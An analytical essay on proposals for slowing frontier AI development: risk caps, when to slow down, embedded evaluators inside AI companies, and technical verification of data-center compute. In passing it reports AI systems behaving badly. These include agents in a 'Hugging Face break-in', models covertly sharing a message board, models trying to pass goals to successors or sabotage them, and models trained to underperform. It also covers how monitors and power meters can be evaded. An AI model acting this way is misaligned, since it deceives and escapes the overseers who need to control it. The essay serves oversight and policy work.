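A risk cap rewards a company for reducing danger by any method that works. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an AI design that is ten times less efficient but safer. A company that chose it under a compute limit would fall further behind. With a risk cap, the design would lower the company's estimated risk and so might let it keep developing when its competitors could not. The companies would also have a reason to adopt it together. The cap would reward them, too, for keeping chains of thought readable, paying for expensive monitoring, and giving a named person the authority to shut down a model.

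A risk cap would also put more of the delay in the later, more dangerous stages, as Lifland and colleagues prefer, and could target a specific problem. If a company caught a model trying to pass its own goals on to its successor, using fewer chips would help a little, but the company would need to take the model out of service until it had a remedy, which a risk cap would push it to do.

All of this depends on the assessors' risk estimates being roughly right, and experience would correct them very slowly. A company with a true risk of 1% a month has an 89% chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a company with a risk of 3% a month has a 69% chance. A year without one would therefore do little to show whether an assessor who estimated 1% or one who estimated 3% was right. Lifland and colleagues note that METR's existing outside assessment contains no numerical risk estimates.

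The weight given to each assessor could matter as much as the evidence. Suppose three assessors with equal weights put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 5%. The average is 1.9%, and the company has to slow down. If the government cuts the most worried assessor's weight to 10% and splits the other 90% equally between the other two, the average falls to about 0.8% and the company no longer has to slow down, although nothing about its models has changed. Using the same weights for every company makes favoritism harder, but it doesn't settle which assessors deserve the most trust.

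Companies would push hard to influence those judgments, and Lifland and colleagues worry that a badly run system could crowd out rules that are harder to game. A government hostile to a company could also punish it by pressing assessors to rate it as dangerous, and nobody could prove that the rating was biased. A compute limit, by contrast, applies equally to every frontier company. Someone might still bribe an official to ignore a violation, but investigators can check a count of chip hours more easily than a judgment about catastrophic risk.

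By November the AI Futures Project had published a much more critical view. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against requiring a company to halt development if auditors find its case for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes work less well than expected. Westover also warns that spies could steal the company's methods even if it never deploys a dangerous model. In Westover's view, competitors would find a promise to stop later harder to believe than a costly slowdown now, and companies might avoid tests that could produce bad news.

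These objections are strongest against a rule about deployment. The August risk cap covers everything a company does, so an assessor could count poor security against the company, and OpenAI's guidelines apply before and during training. Westover's other main argument is harder to answer. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Because there is so much pressure to continue, Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous work and make it look respectable. A standard that no one can meet could instead halt work for so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

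Westover would start with blunter rules, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research, while researchers develop a real science of risk assessment. Lifland and colleagues had also put the risk cap last in their sequence of policies, because it requires competent assessors and a government willing to act on their findings.

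## When to slow down, and what the extra time would buy

People who want the ability to slow AI development disagree about when to use it. "Pacing the Frontier" asks only for preparation, and many of its signers have no date in mind. Dean Ball of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, did not know "whether or when" a slowdown might be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Mowshowitz had considered a forced slowdown premature, partly because the tools for it were so poor. After the Hugging Face break-in, he thought OpenAI in particular might have to halt until it had fixed its alignment problems.

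Lifland and colleagues tied a hard slowdown to a milestone they call Automated Coder, which AI reaches when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The team members' median forecasts range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is very unsure of their own. IFP cites a simple METR model in which more than 99% of AI research tasks are automated by 2032.

The team agreed that a hard slowdown should begin at roughly that milestone, or immediately if the milestone was very near. They disagreed about starting one in August 2026. Some thought this would be clearly beneficial, while others thought it would be neutral or slightly good. All wanted to try a moderate slowdown immediately, so that companies and officials could learn how to run a stricter one.

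In September Amodei argued that the slowdown should start now. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in showed how a group of badly aligned agents could behave. He would let training continue, but companies would have to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

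The AI Futures Project has since gone much further. On December 1, Lifland said the group thinks AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as competition allowed.

### Too early or too late

The argument for slowing down later is that extra time is more useful when AI is more capable. Amodei thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. A commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes similarly argues that stopping for a year at GPT-2, a model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six more months now might decide the outcome because AI agents have made the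 best alignment researchers so much faster.

An early slowdown can also use up time that a government will need later. A country acting alone can slow down only as long as its lead over rivals lasts, so a year of slowdown used before the Automated Coder milestone may not be available after it. Lifland and colleagues expect that starting early would mostly postpone the milestone and do less to lengthen the more dangerous period that follows.

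But the later a slowdown starts, the harder it has to brake. Suppose that AI quality grows as in the earlier example of runaway growth, with each doubling taking 71% as long as the one before, and that a government wants the tenth doubling to finish a year later than it otherwise would:

| Slowdown begins with | Time left at full speed | Pace needed to gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 3.3 years | 77% of full speed |
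| 5th doubling | 9 months | 43% |
| 8th doubling | 10 weeks | 16% |
| 10th doubling | 16 days | 4% |

A government that starts at the beginning can gain a year with a mild restriction. If it waits until the eighth doubling, the year it gains is more valuable, but it must stop most of the work within weeks to get it. If AI progress doesn't speed itself up in this way, the time left shrinks much more slowly and waiting is less risky.

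Officials would also need time to agree that the moment to slow down had come. If they argued for six months about whether the fifth doubling had begun, AI would have doubled in quality more than twice in the meantime. The Automated Coder milestone is easy to dispute because it depends on what a company would choose in a situation it never faces. Lifland and colleagues worry that AI could pass more dangerous milestones before anyone agreed it had passed this one, or that the government would change its mind.

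A trigger based on visible misbehavior has a similar weakness. For months, OpenAI trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and Mowshowitz notes that the company discovered this only after the attack on Hugging Face. Westover's warning about braking near a cliff edge also applies.

The August compromise of a moderate slowdown now and a hard one later deals with some of this. It uses little of the time that a country might want to save, and it lets auditors practice before mistakes become serious. It also sets a precedent, which Lifland and colleagues expect would make later restrictions easier to impose. Someone would still have to decide when to begin the hard slowdown.

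### What the time is for

Under most of the proposals, the extra time would go first to alignment research. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly. Researchers can now watch models cheat, deceive and attack other systems, whereas in 2023 they could mostly just speculate about such behavior. A Google DeepMind signer who goes by Xerxes said researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters.

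*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, explains why one block of extra time might not be enough. It argues that developers need time at each stage of AI development to make sure that the AIs they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. AI systems that do alignment research would help a lot, because they get more safety work done each month, but they are available only once AI is fairly capable, which is another reason to save time for later.

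Companies also need time to improve security. Lifland and colleagues judge that US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined foreign government. If a company races to build a very powerful model under those conditions, others may steal it. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the company further ahead of its rivals when its lead matters most.

Outside the companies, Leicht is concerned with institutions that work on fixed schedules. Network defenders may still be dealing with Claude Mythos when a freely downloadable model of similar strength appears. A legislature can't easily regulate models if passing a bill takes longer than a model generation. Some oversight bills in Congress rely on regular reports, but a lot could go wrong between two quarterly reports in 2027. Leicht compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic, which spreads the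 same number of cases over a longer period so hospitals can cope.

Amodei also wants time for the public to deliberate about how society uses AI, but a year of debate might not be worth much if people don't know what is happening inside the companies. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, another signer whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions about AI without that knowledge, so he would start with more transparency about training, internal use of models and the pace of progress.

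### How much safer a delay would make us

Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to advance alignment. His second essay goes further, saying that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He quantifies neither claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming.

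In the example behind their monthly risk cap, Lifland and colleagues assume a slowdown cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. They chose both figures "for the sake of example" and say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI would take off and how hard alignment is.

These are all judgments, because nobody has observed an AI takeover or compared a world that slowed down with one that didn't, and no experiment has measured how much risk a year of alignment research removes. The 75% and 40% figures are most useful for working out what else a person who accepted them would have to believe.

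If the whole fall from 75% to 40% came from one extra year, and each further year cut the remaining risk by the same proportion, two years would bring the risk down to about 21%, and getting it below 1% would take about seven years. On those assumptions, Amodei is right that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and Lifland is right that making it very small would take many years.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about alignment. Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the work. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If Lifland is right, a short delay is mainly useful for arranging a longer one, which is how Larsen and Dean would use theirs.

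### What a delay would cost

The most serious downside of slowing down is that medical cures would arrive later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a one-year delay would lead to a great many deaths. IFP also lists slower economic growth and later scientific breakthroughs as possible downsides, and warns governments not to take a decision to slow down lightly.

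How much a slowdown would delay new medicines depends on what limits their development. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) discuss the objection that AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. They accept that trials are a bottleneck and ask whether drug testing could be made faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations. Where trials are the limit, a year's delay in AI capabilities might postpone a treatment by much less than a year. A slowdown that moved chips from AI research to serving customers could even help medical researchers get more out of existing models.

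The companies would lose revenue if a rival released a better model while they waited. Investors don't seem to mind short waits. In the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Parekh (2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on news of its 14-day wait and its pretraining delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long slowdown.

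Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes how a company could limit its losses from pausing alone. It would stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and resume training if its pause didn't lead others to pause. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were following.

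Leicht objects to a full pause because AI development might resume under worse conditions. According to *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a response to his post "Press Play To Continue", he thinks present conditions are unusually good, with few chips sitting unused, several developers competing near the frontier, and liberal democracies controlling the supply chain. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* interprets his argument as treating a pause like a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which is a bad bet if the present is better than average.

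People can use a pause to change the odds, though, so it isn't a random draw. If researchers spend it making real progress on alignment, the world might be better off even with a less favorable balance of power. Leicht's point about unused chips is harder to dismiss. Lifland and colleagues share it, and warn that a large stock of chips kept out of capability research could produce a very fast takeoff if an international agreement collapsed. The argument is weaker against pacing, which Leicht supports, because development continues under pacing.

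Some people fear that AI development would never properly restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on better chips and rising investment, and that investment depends on momentum. A pause would scare off investors and probably bring on an "AI winter", leaving only the slow improvement in chips to drive progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

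In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds this fear hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. If the technology is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also thinks that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little. Investment could dry up for some years, but wolajacy's argument depends on the stronger claim that no later generation would fund the technology again.

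Doing nothing is also risky. IFP expects that if serious harm occurs before governments have prepared, the public will demand action and governments may respond with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centers. A ban would slow AI research and take away computing power that could help with other problems. Leicht suggests that even committed technological optimists might prefer pacing, because it could spare the industry a much harsher crackdown later.

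### Resilience as another answer

Kapoor and colleagues would put most of the effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them. They call it the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it "must become central". They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. They agree that slowing down can gain valuable time, but they object to treating it as the main way to keep society safe and to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

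The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* adds the political argument that many ways of improving resilience don't require governments to take extraordinary powers, such as the power to restrict which models companies can release. The essay acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in resilience.

The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The need for resilience is also growing. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

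IFP had answered part of Kapoor and colleagues' objection in August, before they made it. Its version of pacing would allow faster progress than today's and put some of the freed staff and compute into resilience. IFP also wants federal agencies to invest more in defenses against cyberattacks and biological threats, whether or not a slowdown happens.

Whether resilience can come first depends largely on how fast the danger arrives. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but doubt that it is as close as many forecasts imply, noting that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote in their first tests. If they are right, hospitals, utilities and software companies have years to prepare. If the July signers are right, several generations of models may arrive before these defenders can fix the flaws that one model found, and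 they would need a slowdown to finish. Better defenses would also be less effective against an AI system that its developers had lost control of than against a criminal using one they still controlled. But a government can start funding defenses now, without first agreeing on a trigger for a slowdown or a way to measure the speed of AI.

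## Placing outside evaluators inside AI companies

Checking that companies obey a limit on AI development requires evidence that is mostly inside the companies. The pacing plan Amodei published in September therefore starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organization, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how the company trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies.

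Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. A model that did so could sabotage its successor while only the company's staff were using it. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model, and testers can't learn that from the model alone. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee with deep access to OpenAI spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring and found new vulnerabilities.

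### What Anthropic and OpenAI have set up

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

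METR followed on October 15. Six of its employees now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

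Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI on September 12, but the company has delivered less so far. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced work with four organizations. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

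NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the program as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is equally blunt that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Three sets of terms, drawn from Transluce, EconoTimes, Mowshowitz and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), show how much the word "embedded" can cover:

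| Evaluator | Size and length | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can remove information in set categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, monitoring systems and researchers to talk to | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information; Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
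| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, and selected tests and records | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results about internal-only models |

All three organizations may tell readers where these restrictions weakened their conclusions. Apollo has already complained that OpenAI narrowed its pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't agreed on the details.

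### What an evaluator would have to see

None of OpenAI's four announced assessments covers how the company divides its compute or which models its researchers use. Enforcing limits on either would require records other than those used for the assessments.

For a compute share, an evaluator needs the company's job logs and enough access to find out what each job really did. Lifland and colleagues want auditors to confirm that chips listed as serving customers did serve them, and that the company didn't train on the results. A small team can't inspect everything, but it can take samples. Suppose that a company disguises capability research that uses 5% of its chip time. If evaluators choose 59 hours of chip time at random and investigate each one, the chance that they hit the disguised work at least once is

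1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95%

Choosing jobs at random would work much worse, because one training run can use a large share of the chips but count as only one job among thousands. Sampling also fails if the company runs forbidden work on chips that aren't in the records, so evaluators would need technical checks on the data centers too.

To check a limit on capability, evaluators would need the results of all internal tests, including those on unreleased models, and permission to run their own. They would also need training records to check whether the company had taught a model to underperform. Lifland and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could read all the company's research for signs of this. Under terms like Transluce's, an evaluator might discover that an internal model had passed the limit and be unable to tell the public.

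To check compliance with an age rule, evaluators need logs that show which model did each piece of research and when that model finished training. They would also have to read some of the work, since a company could label research as routine maintenance. The logs contain a company's best ideas and are much more sensitive than a count of chip hours, so an age rule could require some of the most intrusive checks even though it is very simple to state. A cap on estimated risk would require access to most of the same material, plus the company's emergency plans and frank conversations with the people who would carry them out.

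Even with complete access, evaluators might not be able to judge risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the focus on auditing is premature. Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. These gaps matter most for a risk cap, which depends on predicting what models might do.

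Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. One claim in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. One clear example in the logs would disprove this, but finding none would prove little unless the logs were complete and Apollo could recognize subversion in them.

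### How far the comparison with banks holds

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keep teams of examiners at the largest banks. The examiners read internal records, question managers and tell the bank to correct weaknesses. They can follow a problem as it develops instead of waiting for the next published accounts. Evaluators who can watch a model during training have a similar advantage.

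However, bank examiners work for the government. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, the bank can't choose them or send them away, and their agency can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too little independence, too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges finds the comparison with a bank regulator so misleading that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

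The evidence doesn't support accusing Anthropic of bad faith, since the company has also asked governments to make such access compulsory. But the point about authority is right. Bank examiners also have established accounting rules and capital requirements to apply, and AI evaluators have nothing comparable. The AI arrangement is more open in one respect, because METR publishes its findings while most bank examiners' findings stay confidential. METR has to publish them because publicity is the only pressure it can apply.

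Supervisors with legal power may still not use it in time. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found weaknesses at the bank but hadn't done enough to make it fix them quickly. If AI research accelerates as the signers of the July statement fear, an evaluator's warning could be out of date within weeks.

### Disclosure laws, whistleblowers and government staff

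AI developers already have some legal duties to disclose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that the company supported California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, so that developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents. Lawmakers would then use this evidence to write more precise rules. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act gives them 72 hours.

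OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident voluntarily, and IFP points out that neither law would have required it to. In California, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the break-in hurt nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe, which a company could dispute. A reporting law meant to support pacing would have to cover escapes that cause no physical harm, because they may be the only warning before a harmful one.

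IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require incident reports and disclosure about risk management. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. Lifland and colleagues think whistleblower interviews and protections might be enough to verify compute shares if the penalties were harsh enough, although they would still prefer to have auditors inside the companies. A company would struggle to keep a big training run secret because so many of its engineers would have to work on it.

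That safeguard gets weaker as AI takes over the research. A handful of managers with thousands of agents could run a forbidden project without most of the staff knowing. Employees who do know may have trouble getting the information out through an evaluator. Under Apollo's terms, even if a researcher described a violation to the team in detail, Apollo couldn't publish the account unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. A law could help by protecting employees who talk to evaluators and letting evaluators report what they hear to a regulator.

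The government could also place staff from CAISI inside the companies. They would answer to the public, and no company could end their contracts, but they would be more exposed to political pressure than a nonprofit's staff. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise senior officials and AI companies directly. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend an average of at least $400 million a year on evaluation. Without more money, CAISI would struggle to hire people who could challenge a company's own experts.

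### Who chooses the evaluators, and who has to listen

Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Donations fund METR, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond the cost of compute, equipment and workspace. These arrangements remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but AI companies still decide whom to admit. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee and can refuse requests for more access. Accenture, by contrast, earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

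An evaluator that needs a company to invite it back has a reason to soften its criticism. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies had shaped the exercise. Companies could drop out without public notice, and METR left out some unflattering claims. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A financial auditor with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw.

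A government could reduce this dependence by charging companies a fee and assigning evaluators to them, much as national banks pay for their supervision without choosing their examiners. Anthropic has given itself until December 15 to propose how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

Too few people can do this work, whoever pays them. METR has six employees at Anthropic, which has about 5,600 staff on LinkedIn, so each evaluator has more than 900 people to keep up with. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so one nonprofit is checking both main rivals. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who warned that evaluators need expertise suited to the particular system and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. Accenture can hire faster than a nonprofit, but it will need people who can both run a standard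 test and recognize a misleading experiment.

Even a small team with good access can correct a company's public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. The company's central estimate was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

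Anthropic's redactions still keep outsiders from checking much of METR's report on the speedup. In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, asked for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026). Commercial secrecy is a much weaker reason for refusing a legislature a confidential copy than for refusing to publish the report. If Anthropic refuses again, lawmakers will have to rely on METR's judgment about evidence they can't see.

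A company can also disagree with its evaluators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could publish that opinion but had no power to make Anthropic act on it. At OpenAI, Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which will also receive the unredacted report, is influential but is part of OpenAI's own organization.

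Amodei's policy essay proposes a law requiring a qualified third party to test the most powerful models and allowing the government to block a model's deployment if the results show unacceptable risk. To enforce a limit on automated research, the government's power would also have to cover training and internal use. Otherwise, a company barred from selling a model could still use it to build the next one.

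## Checking how data centers use their computing power

Rival governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors the freedom that embedded evaluators have, so they would need ways to check how the other side uses its chips without learning its secrets. IFP thinks the US government could already enforce limits on American companies through the threat of legal action. Under an agreement with another country, however, the parties would currently have to inspect data centers on a large scale or shut them down, and IFP warns that without better technology, "pacing" could in practice mean pausing.

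Chips are easier to check than the other ingredients of AI. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that anyone can copy data and algorithms, whereas chips are physical objects that a verifier can count. Chips also come from a few suppliers, and large numbers of them need big buildings and a lot of electricity.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. A verifier has to confirm that the work a country or company declares is what it claims and follows the rules. The verifier also has to confirm that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. For known data centers, IFP describes four kinds of technology: meters, security features in chips, spot checks and AI inspectors. It considers none of them mature.

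### Meters

When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate in unison between calculating and exchanging results, so the data center's power use rises and falls about once a second. Power use is less regular when the chips are processing customers' requests, because the requests arrive at different times and vary in length.

A meter can detect this difference without reading any code or data, but very detailed readings can still reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) note in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that attackers have used similar measurements to work out the design of AI models. The parties could keep the raw readings inside the building and release only the conclusion.

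Researchers have tested meters at several distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Collecting them doesn't measurably slow the chips. But the readings pass through software that the data center's operator controls, so a verifier would need a way to stop the operator from falsifying them.

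Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem by clamping their own sensor around the power cables of a single chip. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of sensor but trained the detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one meter for an entire facility, which would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip.

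All four studies also tested training that the operator had tried to disguise:

| Study | What it measured | Result for undisguised work | Result for disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in sensors on nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | External sensor on one chip | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% on the hardest case, or at least 98% with an added rule |
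| Kimpson | External sensor on one chip, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of training flagged | All 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a whole facility | At least 96% of training detected | At least 87% caught within a day |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also slowed training by 28–69%. In the facility simulation, only one of eight disguises worked, and in small-scale tests that one needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same result. A cheater who escaped detection would still train more slowly, which is part of the purpose of a pacing agreement.

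False alarms would be common at scale. The facility detector's 96% result comes with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods, or about three a day. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier misclassified other work as training about 3% of the time. In a data center with 10,000 chips, that would be about 300 false alarms per round of checks. A single alarm could justify a closer look but not prove a violation.

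Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training after a median delay of three seconds and raised only one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used one chip and a very small model. The method also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work, and a bad recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault.

Even a perfect detector of training would leave most pacing rules unenforced. AI agents that do research run as inference, just like agents that serve customers. The detector could help enforce a ban on training, but it couldn't show whether a company was staying within its share of compute for capability research or using a model that was too new.

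Power is an even poorer guide to how much work the chips have done, because the energy a calculation uses varies with the type of calculation and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured this on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. When the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known operating conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6%, which is still more than the 5% of compute that Lifland and colleagues would have left for capability research in August.

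### Security features in chips

A chip can also keep its own records. At startup, it checks that its basic software is an approved version. It then logs what it runs and signs the log with a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. A verifier who checks the signature knows that the log came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it. The log might contain only a count of operations and a hash of the model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code, but the code doesn't reveal what the file contains.

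*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses meters inside a chip that would measure its activity, and ways to recognize frontier training from the number of chips, their steady heavy use and their communication patterns. More advanced mechanisms could prove particular facts about a computing job while keeping its code and data confidential.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor that would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure and produce these records. It could even support claims that certain operations did not take place. Features like these suit an age rule much better than a power meter does. If the records included the hash of every model a chip loaded, a verifier could compare those hashes with a list of models old enough to use.

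Nvidia's chips already have a limited feature, Confidential Computing, that can securely report some properties of the code they are running. Baker and colleagues think chip features could eventually give a more detailed view of how chips are used than any other technical method, but they see severe security problems. Each side would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, or find a way to check that the finished hardware matches its published design. Chips without good enough security might need replacing, which could take years. Baker and colleagues also warn against letting one party use such features to shut down another's chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

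### Re-running a random sample

A verifier can check declared work by repeating some of it. This doesn't require new chips, and it could work roughly as follows:

1. The operator records every task, including the input, the output, the model and the settings.
2. It gives the verifier a hash of each record. The verifier can't read the record from its hash, but the operator can no longer change the record without being caught.
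3. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator sends the matching records to a secure computer that both sides trust. That computer repeats the work, reports whether the results match, and erases its memory.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating each selected task on several different trusted machines, so the verdict doesn't depend on any single machine. IFP compares spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating even though the authorities don't examine every receipt.

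The sample can be surprisingly small. If the verifier re-runs a share f of all tasks and k of them are forbidden, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)^k

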